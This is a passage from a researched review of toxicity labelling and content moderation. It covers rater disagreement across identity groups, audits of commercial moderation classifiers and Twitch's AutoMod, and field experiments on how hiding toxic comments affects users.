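| Has witnessed toxic content aimed at others | 0.78 | 25% |

Some of these differences are large. The largest is by religion, which few discussions of biased moderation put first. Personal experience also matters, apart from group membership. Having been a target of toxic comments raises the odds of labelling a comment toxic almost as much as being LGBTQ+ does, so two gay raters with different histories may label comments very differently. Kumar and colleagues conclude that no single demographic variable or experience determines how people interpret toxicity.

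An odds ratio for a random comment can't show whether two groups object to the same comments. Very religious and LGBTQ+ raters both flag more than average, but they could be flagging different comments. Conservatives and liberals in this study had almost identical odds of calling a comment toxic, yet *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) cites earlier work in which conservative raters were less likely to see anti-Black language as toxic. Both results can be true if conservatives object more to other kinds of comments.

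All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of comments. That figure overstates disagreement on an ordinary site, partly because a split between "not at all toxic" and "slightly toxic" counts as disagreement. The researchers also picked more comments from the ranges of Perspective scores where a pilot had found the least agreement. Only 5% of their comments scored below 0.1, where raters in the pilot agreed 90% of the time.

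People who call a comment toxic also do not always want it removed. About 30% of participants would not have removed any comment from a platform, yet a tenth of those people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic". A platform that treats every "toxic" label as a request for removal will overestimate how much missed offence these people see.

### When the comment is about the rater's own group

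In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) chose raters according to the group each post mentions, whereas general toxicity ratings mix comments about everybody. They collected about 40,000 labels from 828 people in the United States on 6,822 posts about eight groups. Each post had six labels, three from members of the group and three from outsiders.

Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Taken alone, that number says little. Suppose 30% of people would call a certain post toxic, with no difference between members and outsiders. Two random panels of three would still reach different majority verdicts about a third of the time. The better evidence is that the ratings also differed systematically, and that the direction depended on the group:

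- Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did. By the Asian raters' norm, a classifier trained on outsiders' labels would miss offence.
- Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. By the members' norms, the same classifier would make wrongful removals.
- For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced.

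A platform that moved a single threshold to help "minorities" would therefore help some of these groups at the expense of others.

Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic *to the group it targets*, so people outside that group had to guess at its norms. An outsider who overestimates how much a joke would hurt Black readers may not be offended by it at all. The posts were also machine-written, which limits what we can learn from them about real comment sections.

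Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested the role of identity differently, by comparing polarisation within each group of raters with polarisation in random groups of the same size. In four datasets, including the one from Kumar and colleagues, they found that ethnicity and gender were linked to polarisation more often than chance would explain. This suggests that identity matters, but it is unclear whether these groups are more united or more divided than random ones. As printed, the formula gives a positive score to a group that is more divided internally than a random one, while the paper's explanation treats a positive score as disagreement with the other raters.

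They also estimate that researchers need no more than about 20 raters per comment to measure such effects reliably, but many datasets have three to five. With so few raters, some comments remained polarised however the researchers grouped them.

### Reclaimed slurs

The slurs that a community's members have reclaimed should reveal its own norm more clearly than other language does. Chance and colleagues recruited 21 people through the research networks Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. Six to nine people labelled 100 texts for each of three slurs, which target gay people, Black people and women.

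The annotators answered seven questions about each text, including whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and whether a moderation program should report the post. Agreement, measured by overall alpha, was 0.15 for the slur against gay people, 0.06 for the one against Black people and 0.21 for the one against women. Every annotator belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur, so outsiders misunderstanding the word can't explain the low agreement.

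Agreement was highest on whether a use was derogatory, with alpha between 0.19 and 0.33. The annotators were unanimous for only 11–13% of texts on whether the slur was reclaimed at all. When they imagined that the author belonged to the community, alpha for whether to report the post was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs.

The lowest alpha for the reporting question, −0.06, is for the slur against Black people when the imagined author was an outsider. The annotators may have wanted nearly all of those posts reported, and alpha can be low even when annotators mostly agree. If 95% of answers are "report" and the other 5% are scattered at random, pairs agree about 90% of the time but alpha is still zero.

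Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest why LGBTQIA+ people disagree about slurs. A trans interviewee did not use the anti-gay slur because they saw it as belonging mostly to cisgender gay men, and themselves as an outsider. "LGBTQIA+" here covers several communities with different claims to the same word. Other interviewees said their view of a word had changed after they came across reclaimed uses at college or on social media, joined a different community or learned more about the word's history.

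The study is small, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that it represents anyone beyond its participants. Everyone came from a professional network, and fewer than half of the 54 people who signed up finished the task. The texts were also atypical, because the researchers chose ones that another classifier had rated either highly toxic or not toxic. The low agreement is more striking because one might expect people with such similar education to agree more than their wider communities would. But six people are too few to establish how divided a community is.

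The researchers also compared the annotators with Perspective. For each post, they subtracted Perspective's "identity attack" score from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. The table shows the average size of this difference.

| Slur against | Author imagined as a member | Author imagined as an outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gay people | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Black people | 0.42 | 0.14 |
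| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 |

If a post splits a community evenly, the share among six random members will miss the true 50% by about 0.16 on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear wrong by that much. The gaps of 0.14 and 0.18 are therefore about as small as anyone could expect, but the gap of 0.42 is much larger. Perspective gave every text with the slur against Black people a score of at least 0.40, which roughly matches what the Black annotators wanted for outsiders but is far from what they wanted for one another.

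One of the largest gaps came from a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used a British slang word that is also a slur. The whole comparison treats Perspective's score as a probability. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that interpretation, so the contrast between columns is more reliable than any single number.

### Carelessness, missing context and real differences

Some of this disagreement may arise because crowdworkers get tired, misread posts or click at random to finish sooner. Researchers have tried several ways to tell such mistakes from real differences in norms.

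Researchers can ask raters to mark the words that led to their decision. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used these marks to reanalyse HateXplain, a public dataset with the same name as one of the classifiers that Ofcom tested. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training portion. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test portion (42.6%), all three thought the post was at least offensive but disagreed about whether it was hateful.

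Disagreement is common at this line between hateful and merely offensive, but Muhumuza and colleagues seem to overstate this when they argue that it is concentrated there. In the other 545 disputed posts, raters disagreed about whether the post was normal. Posts with the majority label "offensive" were disputed most often (67.9%, against 50.5% for hateful and 35.5% for normal), but that is the middle category, so a hesitant rater could choose either "hateful" or "normal" instead.

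A platform that removes everything offensive would take down all 405 posts whichever rater is right, but one that removes only hate speech risks a wrongful removal or missed offence with each of them.

To test for carelessness, the researchers took the posts on which raters had split between hateful and offensive, and compared each post's raters in pairs. For each pair, they divided the number of words both had marked by the number at least one had marked. This overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, a difference chance could easily explain. Some pairs marked the same words and still chose different labels.

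That is good evidence against misreading but weaker evidence against careless choices, since a bored worker could mark the obvious slur and then pick either label without much thought. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate real differences from noise, because they had three raters per post and no information about who the raters were.

Ivey and colleagues instead use a statistical model. It assumes that each group has one correct label for each comment, and that each rater either gives their group's label or sometimes answers without regard to it. The model gives a low reliability estimate to raters who often depart from their own group's usual answers, and gives their labels less weight. In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority, these estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the raters' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older model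 that assumed one correct label for everybody.

However, the researchers built the simulated groups to have exactly one norm each. The model's assumption that each group has one norm would probably fail in the reclaimed-slur study. A trans annotator who sincerely disagreed with several cisgender gay annotators could be scored as unreliable, and the model would then discount the kind of disagreement that the interviews found. Splitting the group further would help only if researchers knew in advance which split mattered and had enough raters in each part.

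A more direct check is to ask the same person again later. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend measuring each rater's consistency over time alongside agreement between raters. If people contradict their own earlier labels on 15% of comments, for instance, that inconsistency is enough to explain a 15% difference between two raters, but not a 40% difference. Language can also matter. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, cite research in which people found offensive phrases weaker in their second language. Some annotators in the reclaimed-slur study were not native English speakers, and the researchers did not control for that.

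Missing context is probably a bigger problem than carelessness in labelling reclaimed slurs. The annotators saw only the text of a post, without the poster's profile or the surrounding conversation. Two of them read a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" in opposite ways because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. On a real platform, the poster's friends would probably have recognised the reference.

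More context does not always bring agreement, though. Suvarna and colleagues had a language model write a preceding comment and a reply for many of their posts. With these added, group members and outsiders disagreed less about posts concerning Asian and Black people, but more about posts concerning each of the other six groups. The invented conversations may have introduced new ambiguities or given people with different standards more to disagree about.

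### Whose labels stand for a community

Carelessness and missing context explain some of the disagreement within communities, but probably not all of it. A minority community often has no single norm that a platform could adopt, and the error rates researchers calculate for it depend on which members did the labelling.

Suppose 60% of a community finds a comment containing a reclaimed slur acceptable and 40% wants it removed. A random panel of three members will vote to remove it about 35% of the time. If the platform leaves the comment up, researchers using one of those panels will record a missed offence, while researchers whose panel voted to keep it will record a correct decision. A panel of 21 would still get the majority view wrong about 17% of the time. Larger panels give more stable results, but 40% of the community still objects to the comment.

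Few datasets report enough about their annotators to show whose views the labels reflect. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of the datasets it covered, more than half, report nothing about who the annotators were. Six mention annotators' sexual orientation, and three mention their political leanings. The most common way to settle disagreements between annotators is a simple majority vote, which 48 of the datasets use. Some newer models can predict how a particular group of raters would answer, but a moderator still has to choose the group.

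The exit-based formula partly avoids this problem because it can use the share of members who object instead of a verdict for the whole community. In the earlier invented example, an author has a 0.01 chance of leaving after a wrongful removal, and a reader has a 0.0002 chance of leaving after seeing an offensive comment. If a minority author considers their comment acceptable, removing it prevents more exits than it causes only when more than 50 members who object to it would see it. If 40% of members object, the audience must exceed 125 members.

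This calculation still needs a decent estimate of the share. With six raters, the standard error on a share of 40% is 20 percentage points, so the break-even audience could easily be anywhere from 83 to 250. With 20 raters, the standard error falls to 11 points.

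## Audits: who bears which error

Labelling studies show what different people find offensive. Researchers run audits to find out how a moderation system treats those people. They may send a deployed system thousands of comments that people have already labelled and record which it flags. Or they may take a sample of real posts, pay people to label them, and check later which are still up. In principle, they can then count wrongful removals and missed offences separately for each group the comments are about.

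Because people disagree about what is offensive, the error counts in an audit depend on whose labels the researchers used. An audit also doesn't measure the effects of the errors. It can show that a system misses most insults against disabled people, but not how many disabled people leave as a result, so it can't supply the exit rates in the threshold formula.

### Five commercial services

Many websites use another company's classifier instead of building their own. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective and four competing services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services about five million queries based on four public datasets, in which roughly half of the comments were hateful.

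The table gives the results for two of the datasets. Civil Comments consists of long comments from news sites, and its hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen, which is largely machine-written, contains mostly implicit hate, meaning comments that belittle a group through stereotypes or insinuation instead of slurs.

| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable comments flagged | Civil Comments: hateful comments missed | ToxiGen: acceptable comments flagged | ToxiGen: hateful comments missed |
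| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

Every service missed a larger share of the implicit hate. (OpenAI's 33.2% is probably a misprint, since the accuracy printed beside it, 70.3%, implies a miss rate of about 54%.) The pattern reversed on HateXplain's short social media posts, where the services missed only 4–21% of the hateful posts but flagged 41–77% of the acceptable ones.

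Amazon's result on Civil Comments is the best in the table, but at the 0.29% prevalence of hate estimated for Twitter, the same error rates would give a precision of only about 3%. The actual precision might be higher, since most tweets are blander than the acceptable comments in a test set.

Some of these errors come from the threshold and others from the ranking. If we pick one hateful and one acceptable ToxiGen comment at random, Perspective gives the hateful one a higher score about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have caught much more of the hate it missed, but it would also have flagged more acceptable comments. On HateXplain, Google's service scored the hateful comment higher only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, so no threshold would have helped much.

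Hartmann and colleagues also compared eight groups. The services tended to flag too much acceptable speech about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and to miss too much hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. Results also varied widely between services. ToxiGen has 400 comments about Jewish people, half of them acceptable. Google flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the 200 acceptable ones. On a ranking measure where 50% is no better than chance, Google scored 49% on comments about Jewish people and 41% on comments about disabled people, while OpenAI scored 86% and 93%.

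To see whether the names of groups were responsible, the researchers swapped them and compared the scores. "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 on average across the services, and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. In about 35,000 such pairs, terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service, and terms for gay people raised it especially strongly, by 0.24 on average. At a threshold of 0.8, an increase of that size would lead to the wrongful removal of an acceptable comment that should score 0.6. Terms for Latino people mostly lowered the score, which may help explain why the services missed hate against them.

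Google's service did badly on comments about Muslims, but replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" made little difference to its scores. This may be because the service also scores comments for topics such as "Religion & belief" and "Health". If the researchers included those categories, a neutral comment about either religion would get a high score, and so might one about disability. A website that used only the categories for insults and toxicity would then make fewer wrongful removals. But the researchers say the rate stayed high in several configurations, so the topic categories may not fully explain the result.

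Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15–27% of the wrongful flags for four of the services and 6% for Perspective. Counter-speech (replies that challenge hate and often quote it) made up 6–9% for every service. Reclaimed slurs and harmless words that resemble slurs, which the researchers counted together, made up 10% of OpenAI's wrongful flags, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's and none of Google's or Perspective's.

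These percentages are shares of each service's errors, so the zero for Perspective doesn't mean that it handles reclaimed slurs well. Its largest category of wrongful flags, at 23%, was other harmless uses of slurs and swear words, and the two categories are hard to tell apart without knowing who wrote a comment. The two readers also disputed some of the original labels, judging that 2–13% of the "wrongful" flags were hateful and that 7–12% of the "missed" comments were not.

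### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers write messages in a chat beside the video. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, a classifier that holds suspicious messages for a moderator to check, and choose how strict it is. In a fast chat, a message that appears ten minutes late may be almost as useless as a deleted one.

For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues created channels that only they could see. One bot posted messages, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod caught. The team sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets with the discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

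| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Acceptable messages caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (real posts) | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen (mostly implicit hate, machine-written) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (real posts) | 6% | 3% |
| Overall | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod flagged hateful and acceptable messages at the same rate, so it did no better than random flagging. Swearing seems to have led to wrongful flags, as nearly 73% of the acceptable messages it flagged on DynaHate contained profanity. Across the datasets, about 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity.

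The researchers tested the role of slurs more directly in a small experiment. They took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod caught all 110. Nothing else had changed, so the slurs must have made the difference. Surrounding messages had no effect, as AutoMod blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed with 100 acceptable ones.

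Twitch's rules allow people to use some sensitive words in an empowering way. Shukla and colleagues tested whether Twitch's AutoMod filter allows this too. They chose 20 sensitive words and phrases that were not slurs and had a language model, GPT-4o, write harmless messages using them, including some educational ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these messages at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest one.

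The same filter let 84% of acceptable messages through in the main test because most acceptable messages don't contain sensitive words. Suppose 2% of the acceptable messages in a chat contain them, and AutoMod blocks 98.5% of those but only 1% of the rest. It would then block about 3% of acceptable messages overall. But some viewers may use such words in 20% of their messages, perhaps because they often talk about their own disability or sexuality. AutoMod would block about 20% of what those viewers write, which the low overall rate would not show.

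The 89.5% figure comes from machine-written messages about 20 hand-picked phrases, so it doesn't estimate how often AutoMod blocks real viewers who discuss these subjects. It does show that how someone uses a word has little effect on whether the filter blocks the message.

Once AutoMod's filters were on, making them stricter improved performance by only 1.1%, but moving from the middle setting to the strictest blocked another 9% of harmless messages containing sensitive words. Some messages, most of them containing slurs, also disappeared before AutoMod could score them. The researchers suspect that a Twitch-wide filter removed them. If they are right, turning AutoMod down wouldn't let a streamer's viewers use reclaimed slurs with one another.

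AutoMod's results by target group were inconsistent. It blocked more of the hate against men, Black people and mentally disabled people than against other groups, yet on some of the data it let through 98% of the hate against mentally disabled people. A group's protection probably depends heavily on whether people insult it with slurs that the filter detects.

### Posts about experiencing racism

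Test datasets usually record who a comment is about, but not who wrote it. Anyone can write a neutral comment about gay people, so a high rate of wrongful flags on such comments doesn't prove that gay people have more of their own comments wrongly removed. It does make this likely, because people often write about their own lives.

A field study of a neighbourhood-based social network examined real posts in which users described being targets of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, flagged these posts as toxic disproportionately often. Other users also flagged them disproportionately often. In a follow-up experiment, merely witnessing this kind of suppression gave Black Americans a worse view of the community and their place in it.

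A post that reports a racist insult has to describe it and may quote it, so the two can share much of their wording. That could explain the algorithms' errors. It explains the users' errors less well, because they could read the whole post and see that its author was the victim. Some users may have felt that the subject didn't belong on a neighbourhood site. The researchers had some success with rewriting the guidelines for flagging posts, which suggests that part of the problem was how users understood the rules.

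### When both errors fall on the same community

A community can suffer from too many removals and too few at the same time. Hartmann and colleagues found that terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores of harmless sentences in every service, and that the services were especially likely to miss implicit hate against the same group. A gay user of a site that relies on such a service could have a comment about his own life removed and still have to read coded insults about gay people.

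Moving the threshold can't solve this problem. In an invented example, a site receives 100 comments in which gay users joke with reclaimed slurs, 100 coded insults about gay people, and 100 insults with slurs. Its classifier scores the jokes at 0.8, the coded insults at 0.3, and the insults with slurs at 0.95. The gay users want the site to keep the jokes and remove all of the insults, but any threshold low enough to remove the coded insults would also remove the jokes.

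| Threshold | Jokes wrongly removed | Insults missed | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The middle threshold is the worst of the three for this community, even though it looks like a compromise. Small changes to it, such as raising it from 0.5 to 0.7, would leave gay users with exactly the same errors, and the site might wrongly conclude that moderation had nothing to do with their complaints. Real scores are more spread out than these, so errors would change more gradually as the threshold moved.

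If one kind of error clearly drives more gay users away, the rule proposed by Binns and colleagues can still be used to set a threshold, but gay users would bear every error of the other kind. A threshold of 0.2 would also remove a great many comments by other users.

To avoid both errors, the site needs a classifier that ranks the coded insults above the jokes. Newer language models may be able to do this more often. Shukla and colleagues gave several of them Twitch's guidelines as instructions, and the models separated hateful from acceptable messages better than AutoMod did. When the answer depends on who is speaking, a classifier could consider the author's earlier comments or the surrounding conversation. The site would then have to infer who belongs to the community, and would sometimes be wrong.

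### A day of tweets

The datasets in these tests contain far more hate than a real platform does. Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from nearly all public tweets posted in a 24-hour period in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each of the 540,000 sampled tweets using Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. The 0.29% prevalence comes from these labels. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

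About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% had disappeared, but users had probably deleted some of these themselves. Only 8.6% of the hateful tweets had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. Twitter had suspended users at nearly the same rate whether or not they had posted a hateful tweet in the sample (8.4% and 8.2%). When the researchers held other characteristics constant, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets and adult content was 17 points more likely, while the difference for hateful tweets was close to zero.

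Twitter does not appear to have removed clear cases of hate more often than disputed ones. Among tweets with a final label of hateful, 20.4% of those that all three annotators had called hateful were gone, compared with 21.3% of those that only one had. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, but the sample had only 60 of them, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

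All of these tweets predate Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in late October 2022. The February 2023 check came after the purchase, but the researchers attribute the results mainly to the earlier moderation team, which was still in place for roughly the first month after the tweets appeared. The 80% figure is therefore little evidence of how X moderates hate now.

This audit also measures missed offence much better than wrongful removal. When a tweet had disappeared but its author's account was still active, the researchers couldn't tell whether Twitter or the author had deleted it.

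Classifiers work much better in some languages than in others. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best available classifier scored 0.31 for French and 0.02 for Turkish. Hate was about equally common in the two languages (0.60% and 0.50% of tweets), so its rarity can't explain the gap. At the same level of missed offence, Turkish speakers would generally face many more wrongful removals than French speakers.

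### Human review of the highest-scored comments

A classifier that is too inaccurate to delete comments by itself may still be useful for sorting them. In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall. Even GPT-5.1, which newer language models have since overtaken, reached high recall only with very low precision. But the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful ones, and a platform could have people check that group.

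In the earlier example of a million comments, that means reading 32,000 to find about 1,450 hateful ones. If three people checked each comment and each person got through 100 an hour, as the researchers assumed, this would take 960 hours, or about 40 minutes for each hateful comment found.

Reviewers can prevent more harm per hour by starting with the comments that people are likely to see. One simulation ranked tweets by a combination of the classifier's score and the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Of the hateful tweets, 11% had received 80% of this early engagement. Preventing 80% of all engagement with hate in the eight languages would have cost about 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, whereas finding 80% of the hateful tweets would have cost 16.6%. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, the cost of preventing that engagement falls to 2.6%. The moderators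 X reported in 2023 could have prevented only about a quarter of the engagement, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures.

Engagement is a questionable guide for a platform that wants to keep its minority members. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in the first ten minutes, so the simulation treats them as having reached nobody. But a gay user who is insulted in a reply may see the insult even if no one likes or shares it, and may be more likely to leave over it than a stranger who scrolls past a popular hateful tweet. To lose fewer members, the platform would need to rank comments by how many people each is likely to drive away.

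The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read, and it doesn't count the acceptable ones they remove by mistake. Both choices are optimistic. The trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and people on the neighbourhood network flagged descriptions of racism much as the algorithms did. Reviewers who can see the whole conversation and know a community's norm should do better, but a platform would have to hire or train them.

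Even excellent reviewers can judge only the comments that reach them. In the example with gay users, reviewers who checked every comment above 0.5 could restore all 100 jokes, but they would never see the coded insults, which score 0.3. Reviewing the highest-scored comments therefore works better for correcting wrongful removals than for catching this kind of missed offence. To catch the coded insults too, the site would need reports from readers or a classifier that scored them higher.

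## Experiments and activity records: what seeing offensive comments does

To estimate how many people leave because of offensive comments, researchers have to compare people who saw more of them with similar people who saw fewer. Audits can't provide this estimate. Some researchers have chosen at random which users to hide comments from or which hateful posts to report. Others have used Wikipedia's records to see who stopped editing after an insult.

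The results seem to conflict. Ordinary readers spent less time on social media when researchers hid toxic comments from them, and in a later experiment they became more anxious and depressed. People who were abused themselves became less active afterwards.

### Hiding toxic comments from readers

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in the summer of 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded their activity. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 of them, while the other 351 saw everything. The extension treated text as toxic if an open-source classifier scored it above 0.3, which the researchers interpret as at least three in ten raters objecting. It hid 6.6% of what the platforms would have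 shown, or roughly 19 items per person per day.

When a platform removes a comment, it affects both the author and the readers. The extension changed only what one reader saw, and the author never found out, so the experiment isolates the effect on readers.

The researchers' main index of engagement combines time spent, items viewed, reactions, posts, visits, and ad views and clicks. Hiding toxic text lowered it by 0.054 standard deviations, about a twentieth of the typical variation. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and the number of Facebook ads people saw fell by 27%. On Twitter, where the extension hid the largest share of content, people visited less often but didn't clearly spend less time. People also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media, which the extension didn't filter.

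The overall effect is small, and it was significant only at the 10% level when the researchers accounted for similarities between the same person's days. The Facebook result was more robust. A narrower, preregistered index fell by 0.032. The drop was larger among people whose feeds were more toxic to begin with, some of whom may have preferred toxic content.

When people saw less toxic text, the average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If toxicity spreads like this, a missed offence does harm beyond its effect on its own readers, because some of them go on to write offensive comments that other people see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the findings on engagement, other sites and users' own posts in the abstract when they revised the paper in May 2026.

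### Engagement, enjoyment and exit

The researchers ran a survey experiment on 4,120 people in the United States to check whether readers preferred their feeds with the toxic comments in. Each participant transcribed a post in either a toxic or a milder version, and could click to read the comments below it, though clicking earned them nothing. In the hateful pair, the post's author said they hated Black people in the toxic version and Mondays in the milder one. In the profane pair, the author swore at someone in the toxic version and called them misguided in the milder one.

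| | Hateful version, compared with milder one | Profane version, compared with milder one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share who opened the comments | 9.4 points higher | 2.8 points higher (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 | 24, against 35 | 39, against 34 |
| Payment wanted for transcribing 100 more posts | $0.62 higher | No clear difference |

People were more likely to open the comments under the hateful post even though they found the post less entertaining. They also wanted slightly more money to read similar posts, though that difference is not significant if the pilot study's participants are excluded. A platform that looked only at clicks would conclude that its readers wanted more hateful posts.

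Engagement is also a poor measure of whether people leave. A 9.2% fall in average time on Facebook could mean that everyone spent a little less time there, or that about 9% of people quit and the rest carried on as before. Total engagement can even fall while more people stay. For example, suppose a forum has 100 members who each spend 14 minutes a day there. Without a filter, two of them leave because of insults, and the other 98 spend a total of 1,372 minutes. With a filter, all 100 stay, but the 98 get into fewer arguments and spend 10% less time there. The total is then about 1,263 minutes, 8% less than without the filter.

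If those two belong to the minority community, the rule that Binns and colleagues proposed favours keeping the filter, while a rule based on engagement favours removing the filter. The extension experiment measured something close to engagement. It did not estimate how many people left a platform, and six weeks is a short time to observe anyone giving up Facebook.

### Two trials on Nextdoor

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues called for platforms to run experiments themselves, without users' knowledge. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two such experiments on Nextdoor, a network where people talk to their neighbours under their real names. Each involved 100,000 users.

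In the first trial, in 2022, Nextdoor hid comments only after somebody had reported them, by which time many people had read them. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, which started in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments with Perspective as soon as they appeared and hid those that scored 0.7 or above from the newsfeed. That cut views of offensive posts by 95% and of offensive comments by about 70%. People did not visit, read or post noticeably more or less in either trial.

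Despite its many users, the Nextdoor experiment is limited evidence that offensive comments don't drive people away, because those users saw very few comments that met the definition. The published averages appear to be totals for 60 days. If so, the average user without the filter saw about 0.09 offensive posts and 0.24 offensive comments in two months. The filter spared each user about a quarter of one item over that period, compared with about 19 items a day in the extension experiment.

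Nextdoor's filter prevented about 12,000 views of offensive items across the 50,000 people who had it. If each view had a 0.0002 chance of making a reader leave, the rate used earlier to illustrate the threshold formula, the filter would have prevented two or three exits. No trial of this size could detect that, so the result is weak evidence about the exit rate per comment. It is still useful to a platform worried that a filter will drive visitors away, since Nextdoor's did not.

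At a threshold of 0.7, Perspective also misses much offence, especially implicit offence, so Nextdoor users may have seen many comments that they found offensive but Perspective did not flag. The trial left those comments up for both groups.

### Anxiety, depression and loneliness

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a second extension experiment, which measured mental health. The extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit that Perspective scored above 0.33, again for six weeks. The researchers ran the experiment once during the 2024 US election campaign and once in 2025. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 used the extension and completed the later survey. The researchers found no sign that the filter affected who dropped out.

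The first experiment could not separate the effect of losing toxic comments from the effect of having gaps in conversations. So this time, the researchers hid a similar amount of content at random for part of the control group.

The filter cut the share of toxic content in people's feeds from 7.75% to 0.05%. Symptoms of anxiety and depression then rose by 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.25. That is 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. Hiding content at random had no such effect. Twelve weeks after the start, symptoms were still higher among people with the filter, though fewer people answered that survey and the estimate is less precise.

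The researchers also report that the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points. This sounds more alarming than the average change, but it may be partly due to chance. Before the experiment, roughly 3–6% of participants had each score near the cutoff on the depression scale, so if everyone's score rose by one point, about 4% of people would cross it. The estimated increase for depression alone was 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

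The researchers' best guess for why people felt worse with fewer insults in their feeds is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. An angry post may come from a friend, or show that other people care about the same things. The increase in symptoms was larger for people who saw more posts from personal accounts instead of pages and public figures, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where personal ties matter less. The filter also hid a lot of political anger that participants probably agreed with. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts in partisans' feeds favoured the reader's own party, 11% favoured the other party, and the rest were unclear.

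This explanation fits the data but isn't firmly established. The main loneliness estimate comes from only 171 people, because the first group didn't answer those questions at six weeks. Adding the first group's later answers reduces the estimate to 0.21. Loneliness and depression also rose together, so we can't tell which caused the other. The 2022 experiment found no significant change in well-being, although only about half of its participants answered the final survey.

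Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the conclusion that platforms should stop moderating. They measured effects on the people whose feeds they filtered, not on the people toxic posts attack, and did not count offline violence or discrimination. They suggest hiding a toxic post behind a warning that readers can click through, letting readers choose their own thresholds, or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures.

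Their result also depends on what the filter counted as offensive. At a threshold of 0.33, two thirds of raters might see nothing wrong with a post that the extension hid. When it hid a friend's profane joke, the reader experienced something closer to a wrongful removal than to relief from an offence. The extension must have hidden some posts that would have offended the reader and some that would not, and the experiment measured only the combined effect. Hiding only what each reader found offensive might have had a different effect, perhaps even the opposite one.

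### What these samples say about minorities

None of this evidence shows how offensive comments affect members of a minority community. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers split the field results by platform and by how toxic people's feeds were beforehand, but not by race, gender, sexuality or past harassment. The results of Nextdoor's trials aren't split by identity either.

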